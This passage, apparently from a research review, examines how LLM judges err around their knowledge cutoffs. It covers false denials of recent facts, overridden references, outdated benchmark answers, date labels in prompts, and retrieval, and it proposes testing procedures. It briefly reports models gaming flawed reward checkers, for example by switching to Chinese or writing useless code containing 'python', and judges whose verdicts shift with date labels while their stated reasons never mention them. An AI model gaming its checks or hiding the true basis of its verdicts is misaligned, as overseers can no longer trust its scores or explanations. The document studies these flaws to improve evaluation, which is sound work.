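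The researchers also reminded each model that its knowledge has a cutoff and told it to answer "uncertain" if it could not recall a paper. GPT-5.1 then stopped rejecting genuine newer papers, but only because it answered "uncertain" for 94.4% of the newer records. It did the same for 52.7% of the older ones. Qwen3-235B answered "uncertain" for at least 95% of each group. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed much less and still rejected 47.0% of the genuine newer papers on which it gave a verdict. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 became cautious mainly about newer records, answering "uncertain" for 48.9% of them and 8.7% of the older ones.

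The models' ranking is more reliable than their exact rejection rates. Rewording the prompt changed a model's rejection rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. Opus 4.7 rejected 7.2% of the older papers in May 2026 and 15.4% in September, with the same prompt and model name. Anyone using a judge without references should therefore measure its rejection rate with their own prompt, shortly before the evaluation.

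Another test found that a judge was close to guessing. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, had GPT-4o-mini rate 40 true and 240 invented claims about events after its cutoff, on a scale from 1 (not believable) to 7. True claims averaged 4.03, almost exactly the midpoint, and false ones averaged 3.25. When the researchers counted only the false claims for which the model reported no factual basis, the gap shrank to 0.28 points. The model answered as simulated American adults, so an ordinary grading prompt might give different results.

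Warning a judge about falsehoods can also make it trust true claims less. When Guo and colleagues described common persuasion tactics to Gemini 2.5 Flash, its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its rating of false claims did not fall. The drop disappeared when they added a reminder that persuasive language does not make a claim false.

Grading also depends on which verdicts the judge can give. The fact-checking prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026) has three, "supported", "refuted" and "insufficient", and allows "refuted" only if the evidence contradicts the claim. Without that rule, a judge tends to treat a claim as false when the evidence doesn't mention it. A judge that relies on stored knowledge likewise needs to distinguish an answer that contradicts what it knows from one that is unfamiliar.

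Broader fact-checking tests give conflicting results on the effect of the cutoff. *RealFactBench* (2025) reports that performance drops sharply on later claims, but *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) found GPT-4o more accurate after its cutoff (80.45%) than before it (72.57%). A claim made after the cutoff may concern an earlier event, which would make it easier. A judge that rejects whatever is unfamiliar would also score well if most of the later claims were false. Accuracy on true recent claims is therefore more informative than overall accuracy.

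In *GhostCite* (2026), 13 models judged 100 references, half of them genuine, and averaged 38% accuracy even with web search enabled. The most accurate, ERNIE, reached 56% but called 88% of genuine references fabricated. *GhostCite* does not split the results by date, so outdated knowledge may not be the cause.

### When false denials reverse a ranking

A hypothetical test has 1,000 questions, 200 of them about events after the judge's cutoff. The judge has no reference answers. It rejects 80% of the correct answers to those 200 questions and makes no other mistakes.

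| Tested model | Older questions right (of 800) | Recent questions right (of 200) | True score | Recent answers accepted | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer model | 720 | 180 | 900 | 36 | 756 |
| Older model | 760 | 40 | 800 | 8 | 768 |

The newer model is 100 questions better, but the judge puts it 12 behind.

The older model leads by 40 on older questions, and the newer one leads by 140 on recent questions. If the judge rejects a share *r* of the correct recent answers, the newer model's lead on those questions shrinks to 140 × (1 − *r*). The models tie when this equals 40, which gives *r* = 1 − 40/140, or about 71%. Above that rejection rate, the older model ranks first.

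Seven of the 12 judges in Kim and colleagues' test rejected more than 71% of the genuine papers from 2024–2025. At Gemini 2.5 Flash's rejection rate of 59.5%, the newer model would still lead, but by 17 questions instead of 100. At Opus 4.7's rate of 7.3%, it would lead by 90. Checking citations is a different task from grading answers, so a judge's rate in a real evaluation could be higher or lower.

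The ranking reverses more easily if the judge also accepts wrong answers. An older model often gives an answer that used to be right, and a judge with similarly old knowledge may accept it. This helps the older model more, because it gave 160 wrong answers to recent questions and the newer one gave only 20. If the judge rejects a share *r* of the correct recent answers and accepts a share *a* of the wrong ones, the models tie when *r* + *a* is about 71%. For example, a judge that rejects half of the correct recent answers and accepts a quarter of the wrong ones would put the older model ahead, 820 to 815.

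Reporting the recent questions separately would reveal the problem. In the table, the newer model still leads 36 to 8 on those questions, because the judge rejects the same share of both models' correct answers.

Adding more judges may help less than expected. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic grading, cites a study in which nine leading judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes because their errors overlapped. Judges with similar training cutoffs are likely to share false denials too.

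### A current reference that contradicts the judge

An up-to-date reference answer should prevent these errors, and it mostly did in Pęzik and colleagues' news quiz, where the judge often had no answer of its own. Grading is harder when the reference contradicts the judge's stored knowledge.

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) created such conflicts by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones. They used 1,000 questions from each of three datasets (NQ-Open, PopQA and the science set SciQ) and 452 from FreshQA, whose facts change at different speeds. The replacement was either an answer of the same type from another question (a random swap) or a wrong but believable answer written by GPT-5 (a plausible swap). For each question, GPT-4o then wrote one sentence-length answer matching the original reference and another matching the replacement.

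Thirteen judges graded both the original and the swapped answer against each reference. For example, one question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. A random swap changed the reference answer from the tiger Shere Khan to "Bing Russell". A judge that followed the new reference would accept "Bing Russell" and reject "Shere Khan".

The table shows the results for random swaps on FreshQA. Accuracy with the replaced reference is the average of the last two columns.

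| Judge | Accuracy with original reference | Accuracy with replaced reference | Accepted the answer matching the replacement | Rejected the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.1% | 64.3% | 34.6% | 94.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 73.4% | 53.2% | 93.6% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.1% | 98.5% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.8% | 67.4% | 58.8% | 76.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.3% | 73.4% | 51.0% | 95.8% |
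| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.5% | 70.3% | 57.2% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 97.8% | 74.5% | 50.6% | 98.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 96.2% | 72.2% | 58.8% | 85.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93.4% | 77.2% | 78.7% | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 98.9% | 75.7% | 53.9% | 97.6% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 98.1% | 69.7% | 50.8% | 88.7% |
| Qwen 3 4B, reasoning | 97.3% | 86.8% | 96.5% | 77.2% |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning | 97.7% | 93.9% | 97.8% | 88.9% |

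GPT-4o rejected about two thirds of the answers that matched the reference it was given. If it made errors at these rates on all the recent questions in the invented test, the two models would tie at about 783, even though every question had a current reference.

GPT-5 and the two Qwen models trained to reason hardly ever rejected an answer that matched the reference. They mostly erred by accepting the original answer when the reference contradicted it. With updated references, judges that make this error would give credit to outdated answers.

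Lee and colleagues conclude that a larger model is not a safer judge. Their results support this within some model families. Qwen 3 30B, for example, did worse than Qwen 3 4B. But GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. Training to reason before answering seems to matter more than size, since the reasoning version of Qwen 3 30B lost 3.8 points on FreshQA, while the ordinary version lost 28.4.

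### Which references judges override

The losses depended heavily on the size of the conflict. With plausible swaps on FreshQA, GPT-4o fell only from 98.0% to 89.6%, and GPT-5 from 100% to 99.7%. The largest losses were on the science questions in SciQ, where random swaps reduced GPT-4o from 98.5% to 49.8%, and it accepted only 14.0% of the answers that matched the replacement.

To test whether stored knowledge caused the loss of accuracy, the researchers took questions that a judge answered differently from the original reference and made the judge's answer the new reference. The loss nearly disappeared, so the judges could evidently apply a changed reference when it agreed with what they had stored.

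Judges were more likely to override a reference when it named a famous person. Lee and colleagues replaced people's names with those of the 50 people in PopQA with the most Wikipedia page views or the 50 with the fewest. One replacement made Dwayne Johnson the actor who played the Elephant Man. Every judge lost more accuracy with the famous names. The researchers suggest that a judge's strong associations with a famous person clash with the question. They varied only the fame of the replacement, so the experiment doesn't show whether a famous original answer is harder to override than an obscure one.

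Judges were more willing to accept a replaced reference for facts that change quickly than for stable ones. This is encouraging for questions about current office-holders or the latest version of a product, but less so for questions about what came first, whose answers are not supposed to change. A judge that has stored the iPhone as the first touchscreen phone might override a reference that correctly names the IBM Simon, but Lee and colleagues did not test such questions separately.

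### Why better prompts did not solve the problem

Lee and colleagues tried four changes to the grading prompt with GPT-4o. The table shows how many points of accuracy GPT-4o lost when they replaced the reference.

| Prompt | FreshQA, random swap | FreshQA, plausible swap | SciQ, random swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.8 | 8.4 | 48.7 |
| Told to rely only on the reference | 21.5 | 7.4 | 34.1 |
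| Given examples with swapped references | 28.4 | 9.2 | 49.2 |
| Told to reason first | 35.0 | 2.1 | 66.2 |
| Told to reason, with a majority vote over several attempts | 39.6 | 1.9 | 65.4 |

Explicitly telling the judge to use only the reference helped in every column, but GPT-4o still lost 21.5 points on FreshQA with random swaps. Reasoning helped with plausible swaps but worsened most results with random swaps.

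The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o had used its own knowledge to overrule the reference. In the Mowgli example, it wrote that the reference was incorrect and that the answer should be Shere Khan. Asking an ordinary model to reason is therefore no substitute for using a judge like GPT-5.

These experiments probably overstate how often a judge will reject a true update. The replacement references were false, and some were absurd. Lee and colleagues also kept only replacements that conflicted with the judge's knowledge, whereas in a real evaluation many current references will agree with that knowledge or concern something the judge has never encountered. The results for plausible replacements are a better guide to how judges treat real updates, although those replacements are also false. A direct test would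 use facts that changed after the judge's cutoff, with the true new answer as the reference.

A judge also needs a rule for details that the reference doesn't mention. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between two criteria. An answer is faithful to the reference if the reference supports every claim in the answer. It is factually correct if it neither contradicts the reference nor makes a false specific claim. If the reference is "India", the answer "India, which overtook China in 2023" is factually correct but not faithful.

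One study compared seven judges with human labels on 900 answers. For most combinations of judge and tested model, asking about factual correctness instead of faithfulness brought the judge closer to the human labels. With recent facts, though, that prompt makes the judge check a detail such as "in 2023" against its stored knowledge, which again risks the judge denying something true. The human annotators could look such details up. If the question asks only for a country, the safest instruction is to grade the country and ignore the rest.

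### Outdated reference answers

Jiang and colleagues measured how many reference answers were out of date in five popular benchmarks. They used a model to pick out questions whose answers change over time, searched the web for the answers as of July 2025, and compared these with the references. They also asked eight models the same questions and counted how often a model gave the current answer but the benchmark marked it wrong. The percentages in the table are shares of these time-sensitive questions, so the effect on a benchmark's overall score is smaller.

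| Benchmark | Released | Outdated references | Llama 2 7B right but marked wrong | GPT-4o-mini right but marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | July 2017 | 37.1% | 14.7% | 19.9% |
| BoolQ | May 2019 | 63.8% | 9.1% | 17.1% |
| Natural Questions | July 2019 | 24.2% | 10.3% | 24.1% |
| TruthfulQA | May 2022 | 36.9% | 11.3% | 23.1% |
| SelfAware | July 2023 | 28.3% | 15.2% | 22.1% |

On Natural Questions, outdated references lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by about 14 points more than Llama 2 7B's. The researchers conclude that newer models lose more points because they give current answers more often. Their results don't fully support this, since Llama 3.2 3B, which was released after GPT-4o-mini, lost fewer points than Llama 2 7B on all five benchmarks.

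Some of the figures also look too high. BoolQ's questions have yes-or-no answers, so for the reported figures to be right, the answers to nearly two thirds of the time-sensitive ones would have had to flip in six years. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini would have had to give the current answer to almost every question with an outdated reference, despite its October 2023 cutoff. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to extract the current answers from search results, which may have favoured it. When people checked 105 of the retrieved answers, about 90% matched the evidence found, so some apparent changes are probably retrieval errors.

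Outdated documents can hide the problem by leading a model to the outdated answer. Each BoolQ question comes with a passage of text. Without the passage, Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with the current answers 2.67 points more often than with the benchmark's. With the passage, it agreed with the benchmark's answers 12.22 points more often than with the current ones. A higher score on an ageing benchmark can therefore mean that a model has copied an outdated fact.

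A judge will rarely accept a correct answer that contradicts an outdated reference. Lee and colleagues tested a closely matching case by replacing correct reference answers in FreshQA with plausible wrong ones. GPT-4o and GPT-5 each rejected 99.3% of the original, correct answers. The judges were following their instructions, so the tester has to correct the reference or tie the question to a date, as in "Which country had the largest population in 2020?"

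### When the judge supplies training rewards

Developers also use judges to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question and the judge gives each one a reward. GRPO, a widely used method, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation to get the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

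Suppose a model answers the population question four times, twice with "India" and twice with "China". A judge with outdated knowledge gives each "India" a reward of 0 and each "China" a reward of 1. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each "India" gets an advantage of −1 and each "China" gets +1. Training then pushes the model towards the outdated answer. If all four answers are "India", they all get a reward of 0, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

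No published experiment seems to have trained a model with an outdated judge, so the size of this effect is unknown. Studies of other grading errors suggest the size depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. Random rejections do little harm by themselves. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model reached a peak average score of 0.896 on programming tests when the training signal randomly rejected half of the correct programs and accepted 5% of the wrong ones, compared with 0.892 when both error rates were 5%. Each figure comes from a single run.

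False denials fall on recent facts, so they are not random. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic with a checker that rejected correct answers in a common format. The models stopped using the format, then reached nearly the same accuracy as models trained with a perfect checker. Gupta and Joshi report that a model learned to answer in Chinese when a checker rejected answers in English.

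Those models could get around the checker without changing their answers. A model cannot change the date of an event, so to earn a reward from an outdated judge it may have to give an outdated answer or leave out recent facts. Gupta and Joshi also report that progress stalls when false rejections cover a whole domain, and recent events could be such a domain.

Rewarding wrong answers can do more damage. When Egashira and colleagues' checker accepted anything that contained the word "python", the model learned to write useless code, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. Rewarding outdated answers would probably do less damage, because they are wrong on only some questions. But they are easy for a model to learn, since its training text already contains many of them.

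A judge's overall accuracy can hide this risk. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which judges with 81% accuracy or less made the trained model worse, while those with 92% or more improved it. Suppose that a tenth of the training questions have references that conflict with the judge's stored knowledge, and that the judge matches GPT-4o's accuracy on FreshQA, which was 64.3% on such questions and 97.1% on the rest. Its overall accuracy would be about 94%, but it would reject nearly two thirds of the correct answers to the conflicting questions.

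## Controlling the dates that a judge and a tested model see

A judge's dating errors can also come from dates in its prompt. The prompt may label an answer or document with a date, such as "written in 2025", and it may give the present date, which the software around a model often adds to the system prompt. Either date can change a verdict that has nothing to do with time. But a tester can't delete every date, because some questions can't be answered without one.

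### Answers labelled old or recent

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested whether judges prefer an answer because it seems recent. They used 100 pairs of explanations from ELI5, a dataset of answers by Reddit users, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. The judge had to pick the better text in each pair and give a brief reason. The prompt also gave the texts made-up dates, stating that one "was written recently (in 2025)" and the other "a long time ago (in 1950)". The researchers then swapped the dates and ran the judge again, keeping the texts and their order the same.

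GPT-4o chose the first explanation in 72% of pairs when that explanation had the recent label and in 42% when it had the old one. The researchers call this 30-point difference the verdict shift rate. It would be zero for a judge that ignored the labels. GPT-4o's rate on the stories was 16 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate was 16 points on the explanations and 4 on the stories. The cue acknowledgment rate, the share of a judge's reasons that mention the label, was zero for both judges. Their reasons cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

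The verdict shift rate can understate how many verdicts changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel. A shift of 30 points on 100 pairs could mean that 30 verdicts moved towards the recent label, or that 40 did and 10 moved away from it.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) extended the test to six judges in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. The table shows five of them.

| Judge | Shift on explanations (points) | Reasons mentioning the date | Shift on stories (points) | Reasons mentioning the date |
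|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, had the largest shift on stories (71 points) and never mentioned the date. GPT-4o's shifts are identical in the two papers, so the second paper probably reuses the first one's results rather than confirming them.

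Swapping the labels is a better test of whether a label influenced a judge than reading the judge's reasons. When the models judged explanations, Gemma's and Qwen's reasons often included the date and Llama's never did, but the verdicts of all three shifted by about the same amount. When the labels gave the author's ethnicity instead, 46% of Qwen's reasons for its verdicts on explanations included it, yet its verdicts shifted by only 3 points.

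Labels giving the author's gender produced shifts of up to 6 points with no consistent direction, which gives a rough idea of the noise. Gemini 2.5 Flash's 4-point shift on stories is within that range, but most of the other date shifts are much larger.

Changing the label did not make a scientific explanation any less correct, and the judge had the full text, though a 1950 date could be a reason to suspect that the explanation was out of date. For stories, an old date does not give even that reason for a lower score. However, the 75-year gap is extreme, and neither study tested labels only a year or two apart. The judges are also older models, so the size of the effect in current ones is unknown.

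### Dates on search results

In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) looked for the same preference in rerankers, models that sort search results by relevance. They tested seven older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

In one experiment, four open models chose the more relevant of two passages that human assessors had rated equally relevant. The researchers then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025, and asked again. On average, Llama 3 8B reversed 25% of its choices, Llama 3 70B 21%, Qwen 2.5 7B 12% and Qwen 2.5 72B 9%. The researchers did not test the recent date on the preferred passage and the old date on the other, so some reversals may come simply from adding text.

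In the other experiment, all seven models sorted 100 passages. The researchers dated the top passage 1926, the next one 1927 and so on down to 2025, then had the models sort the list again. The top ten became 0.8 to 4.8 years newer on average, depending on the model and the collection, and one passage moved 95 places. If the models had sorted by date alone, newest first, the top ten would have become 90 years newer. The direction of the shift is also weak evidence that the models prefer newer dates, because the top ten started with the ten oldest dates and any passage that entered it would have made it newer.

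The paired test is the better evidence that models prefer recent documents, and it suggests that the preference is weaker in larger models. Such a preference would do the most harm in a search for prior art, where an old document can decide the case.

### The present date in the system prompt

Many open models come with a chat template, code that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. The template often inserts the current date, so a tester who repeats an evaluation a day later may send a different prompt without knowing it.

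*The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) measured the effect of the date on six open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters. Each model answered 96 items from each of four benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics, following instructions and programming. The items were run under nine dates between 2024 and 2026, with everything else fixed. Repeating a run with the same date reproduced every answer exactly.

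When the date changed, a median of 6.6% of items switched between right and wrong, but the score moved by a median of only 2.3 points because the switches partly cancelled out. For example, if four of 96 answers go from right to wrong and two go from wrong to right, 6.3% of the items have switched but the score has fallen by 2.1 points.

In one case, the question was which values of *x* make *x*² + 1 equal to zero in arithmetic where 2 counts as 0. Given the date 10 February 2025, Llama 3.2 3B answered that there were none. Given 12 February, it correctly answered *x* = 1.

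The table shows the average share of items that switched. Batch size, the number of prompts a computer processes at once, slightly affects how the computer rounds numbers.

| Model | Two dates in 2024–2026 | Two consecutive days | Same date, different batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.0% | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.3% | 3.6% | 4.7% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 15.9% | 16.0% | 16.4% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 5.9% | 6.1% | 4.9% |
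| Mistral Small 24B | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 9.5% | 8.9% | 8.6% |

So the date is not unusually disruptive. The difference is that a tester chooses the batch size, while the date changes by itself.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report larger effects. They tested nine models with every date in 2024 and compared each model's scores on its best and worst dates. The gap averaged 2.5 points on multiple-choice questions, 4.8 on programming and 7.8 on mathematics, where it reached 14 points for one model. Much of the difference between the two studies comes from how they measure the effect, since scores on the best and worst of 366 dates will differ more than scores on two random dates. The mathematics gaps are also nearly all multiples of 1/132, which suggests a sample of about 132 questions. With a sample that small, a few changed answers would move the score by several points.

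Commercial models are affected too. GPT-5.1's score on a set of difficult science questions varied by up to 4 points over one week in December 2025, although two runs on the same date always gave the same score.

Changing the date seems to change answers that a model was already unsure about. On general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave an average probability of 42% to answers that changed with the date and 84% to answers that did not. Rewording the system prompt changed that model's accuracy about as much as changing the date did. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues looked for dates that were better in general and found none. A date that raised one model's score raised another's no more often than expected by chance.

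The date given to a tested model can also affect a judge's verdict by changing the answer the judge reads. When a model received the same instruction with two different dates, 38% to 81% of its answers differed in at least one character. Zahran and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare such pairs of answers. When the answers differed, GPT-5.4 picked the same winner 61% to 73% of the time, whichever answer came first. Neither study varied the date in the judge's prompt. A judge's close verdicts probably change as easily as a tested model's uncertain answers, but this needs to be tested separately.

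### Evaluation tools leave the date open

Zahran and colleagues also checked eleven widely used evaluation tools and leaderboards. None fixes the date by default or records it as a separate field in the results. Four can keep the full prompt in a log or cache, from which someone could recover the date.

The date in a prompt may not be the date of the run. Llama 3.1's template inserts 26 July 2024 unless someone supplies another date. In the logs of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, Llama 3.2 3B also had that date in its prompts, although the run was on 27 September.

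Published papers have the same gap. Zahran and colleagues found 16 conference papers that ran a model whose template inserts the current date. None of the papers stated that date, though 13 named the type of graphics processor and 10 gave the temperature setting or an equivalent.

### When a judge needs a date

Removing the date is safe for a mathematics problem but not for a question about the current president. When the answer depends on the date, the date's position in the prompt also matters. Phan and Nguyen tested this with 80 old Vietnamese addresses that did not name the province. With reasoning off and today's date in the system prompt, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers. With reasoning on and "as of" with a month and year at the start of the question, seven of eight models never gave only the old province.

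These two results differ both in reasoning and in where the date was placed. But Phan and Nguyen also report that, for most models, the same date worked better in the question than in the system prompt. This fits the earlier finding that a date line does not fully change the date a model assumes. The models tested included recent ones such as GPT-6 and Kimi K3, but each result comes from a single run.

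When a prompt includes an outdated document, it should give the date the document stopped applying as well as its publication date. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 50 cases in which a recommendation or rule stopped applying on a known date. They gave four models each old document twice, once with the present date set to when the document still applied and once with it set to after that. Changing the present date alone had little effect on the answers. When the prompt also stated when the document had stopped applying, Qwen 2.5 72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 47. The two smaller models improved less.

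A judge that grades with old documents should see a note such as "valid until 30 June 2025". The dates the judge needs depend on the task.

| Task | Dates the judge needs |
|---|---|
| Which of two stories is better? | None |
| Which country has the largest population now? | The date that "now" refers to, in the question, and the period for which each document is valid |
| When did Apple first sell the iPhone? | The dates in the records |
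| Was this idea new on 10 March 2015? | The cutoff and each document's publication date |

The judge doesn't need the date of a tested model's answer for any of these tasks. In a novelty check, a program can first remove documents dated on or after the cutoff. The judge can then compare the idea with the remaining documents without seeing their dates.

### Fixing and swapping the dates

1. Find out which date each model receives. For an open model, print the complete prompt after the template has run. For a commercial model, ask for today's date with an empty system prompt and no search. A correct answer means that the provider adds the date.
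2. Fix the date for every tested model and judge. If the questions do not depend on time, remove the date or choose any recent one. If they do, use the date on which someone last checked the reference answers, and put it in the question. If a provider adds its own date, run all the models on the same day.
3. Save the complete prompt with every answer and verdict, and report the date next to the temperature setting.
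4. Remove labels the judge does not need, including when an answer was written and which model wrote it, since a model's name can also suggest a date.
5. Rerun a sample with different dates, using only items whose correct verdict stays the same. For the present date, try two or three others. For labels that have to stay, swap them between the two answers or documents. Also repeat one run with nothing changed, to measure how often verdicts change anyway.

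Suppose a judge compares 200 pairs of answers, A and B, first with the recent label on A and then with it on B.

| | A wins with the recent label on B | B wins with the recent label on B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins with the recent label on A | 80 | 34 |
| B wins with the recent label on A | 10 | 76 |

A wins 114 pairs (57%) with the recent label and 90 (45%) without it, a net shift of 12 points. But 44 verdicts (22%) changed, 34 towards the recent label and 10 away from it. If only 8 verdicts (4%) change when the tester repeats a run unchanged, the labels explain most of the changes. The tester should report the 12-point shift, the 22% of verdicts that changed with the label and the 4% that changed on the repeat run, and count the 44 pairs as ties or send them to a human grader.

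## Giving a judge search results and records, and auditing it

When a judge lacks a fact, the software around it can let it search the web, or give it documents from a curated collection that dates every version, or a record of which document replaced which and when. Like the judge's stored knowledge, each of these sources can be out of date or incomplete.

Giving a judge the right text can matter more than the choice of judge. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone. Chance is 0.5. The judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the text that the answers should have followed, and 0.775 to 0.795 with it.

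In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that its search results did not give a cost. A judge that saw only this reply made three attempts at grading it and found nothing wrong. When the judge also saw the search results, it pointed out that they gave a price range.

### Web search and curated collections

The most direct comparison of these options concerns German law, and it tests models as question answerers rather than as judges of other models' answers. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, wrote 115 questions about provisions that changed after November 2024, by which time the tested models' training data had ended. In one, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. The law required a signed letter until 1 January 2025, when an email became enough.

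In the two curated settings, a program read the date in the question and removed every version of the law not in force then. It then supplied provisions from the remaining versions, selected either by their similarity to the question or by the model from the statute's table of contents. The table shows how often answers got full marks for the outcome and for applying the right version of the law.

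| What the model received | GPT-5.1, outcome | GPT-5.1, version | Claude Sonnet 3.7, outcome | Claude Sonnet 3.7, version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.0% | 13.9% | 24.3% | 5.2% |
| Web search | 47.0% | 16.5% | 63.5% | 55.7% |
| Curated, by similarity | 83.5% | 74.8% | 87.0% | 70.4% |
| Curated, by table of contents | 83.5% | 73.0% | 83.5% | 71.3% |

The outcome scores without documents are inflated because many questions have a yes-or-no answer that a model can guess. GPT-5.1 got 40% of the outcomes right but never earned full marks for its legal reasoning. Web search helped it much less than it helped Claude. Searching was optional for both models, so GPT-5.1 may have searched less often.

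The other 197 questions required a version of the law that has since changed. With web search, models scored 0.20 to 0.24 points higher (out of 1) on cases set after October 2014 than on earlier ones. The other settings showed no significant difference. Web search therefore seems to favour current law even when the question is about the past.

The curated collection had an advantage because the researchers wrote the questions from the same database of laws that they later searched. A real collection will sometimes lack the relevant version.

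The same caution applies to *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025), in which models rated about 6,100 claims on the six-step truth scale of the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Web search raised GPT-4o's average F1 by 0.50, but Google's Gemini models did worse with search than without it. The Gemini models' answers almost never contained a link, so they may have made little use of the search results.

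GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.90 with a curated collection of summaries. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's own verdict, and the right summary was among the top three results for 96% of claims. The models mostly had to find and copy the verdict, so the test does not show how well they would judge from good evidence alone.

Search can also fail to help. In *CaseFacts* (2026), a test of claims about US Supreme Court decisions, open web search lowered a model's accuracy from 60.0% to 57.4%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

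### Outdated pages among the search results

A search often returns an outdated page alongside a current one. *HOH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this harms models' answers, using questions about facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. Every prompt included the current date, the date of each passage and an instruction to prefer the newest information. The table compares prompts that paired the current passage with an outdated one to prompts that paired it with a passage merely on a similar subject.

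| Model | Correct, similar passage added | Correct, outdated passage added | Wrong, similar passage added | Wrong, outdated passage added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.2% | 83.0% | 4.1% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.3% | 68.1% | 4.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.8% | 55.6% | 3.5% | 21.7% |

In the remaining cases the model did not commit to an answer. These models are small and old by current standards, and newer ones may do better.

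Making the search engine favour recent pages helped only partly. The share of questions with an outdated page in the top five results fell from 88% to 50%, but the share with the current page also fell, from 87% to 70%. The better way to sort the two passages by date depended on the model. Llama 3.1 70B was correct 90% of the time with the newer passage first and 75% with the older first, while Qwen 2.5 7B was correct 42% of the time with the newer first and 70% with the older first.

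It is safer to remove inapplicable versions before the judge sees them, as Prior and colleagues did. This requires each version's start and end dates, which web pages rarely give.

### Searching only when the judge is unsure

Searching the web for every answer a judge grades is slow and expensive. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a judge that first grades from stored knowledge and searches only if its uncertainty is above a threshold. It then grades again, and if its uncertainty is above a second threshold, it gives no verdict and the answer goes to a person.

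The tester sets both thresholds using answers whose correct grades are known, to keep the error rate among accepted verdicts below a chosen limit. A small sample can have a low error rate by chance, so the tester compares the upper confidence bound, not the observed rate, with that limit. If 5 of 100 accepted verdicts are wrong, the observed rate is 5%, but the upper 95% confidence bound is about 10.2%. If the limit were 10%, the tester would have to make the thresholds stricter and accept fewer verdicts.

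With a limit of 20%, Qwen3-14B settled about 45% of questions from the trivia set TriviaQA without a search. The limit holds only if new questions resemble those used to set the thresholds. A judge may be so sure of a false denial that it doesn't search. The tester won't notice this if the labelled questions are all about old events, so the questions should include events from after the judge's cutoff.

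### A record of what replaced what

For laws, standards and software, a tester can give the judge a list of replacements. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested how judges use such a list with RFCs, the numbered documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. An official index records which RFC replaced which. They chose 48 replacements and built four kinds of answer around them.

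| Kind of answer | Example | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Cites RFC 6312 for a question about October 2026, although RFC 6342 replaced it in August 2011 | Reject |
| Control | Cites RFC 6342 for the same question | Accept |
| Date control | Cites RFC 6312 for a question about a date before the replacement | Accept |
| Decoy | Cites RFC 6810, which a newer RFC updated but did not replace | Accept |

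A fault and its date control contain the same answer and differ only in the date in the question. A judge that rejects every old citation will catch the fault but wrongly reject the date control. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 faults, about as many as the best judges, but also rejected 43 of the 48 date controls. With two worked examples in the prompt, it rejected only five. The four judges in the main test hardly ever made this mistake.

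The judges saw the title, date and abstract of both documents, but no sentence saying that one had replaced the other. Shah and colleagues counted a fault as caught only if the judge gave replacement as the reason. The judge's reason also matters for false alarms. Given only the texts, three of the judges objected to about two in five controls, but none of these objections concerned whether the document was current.

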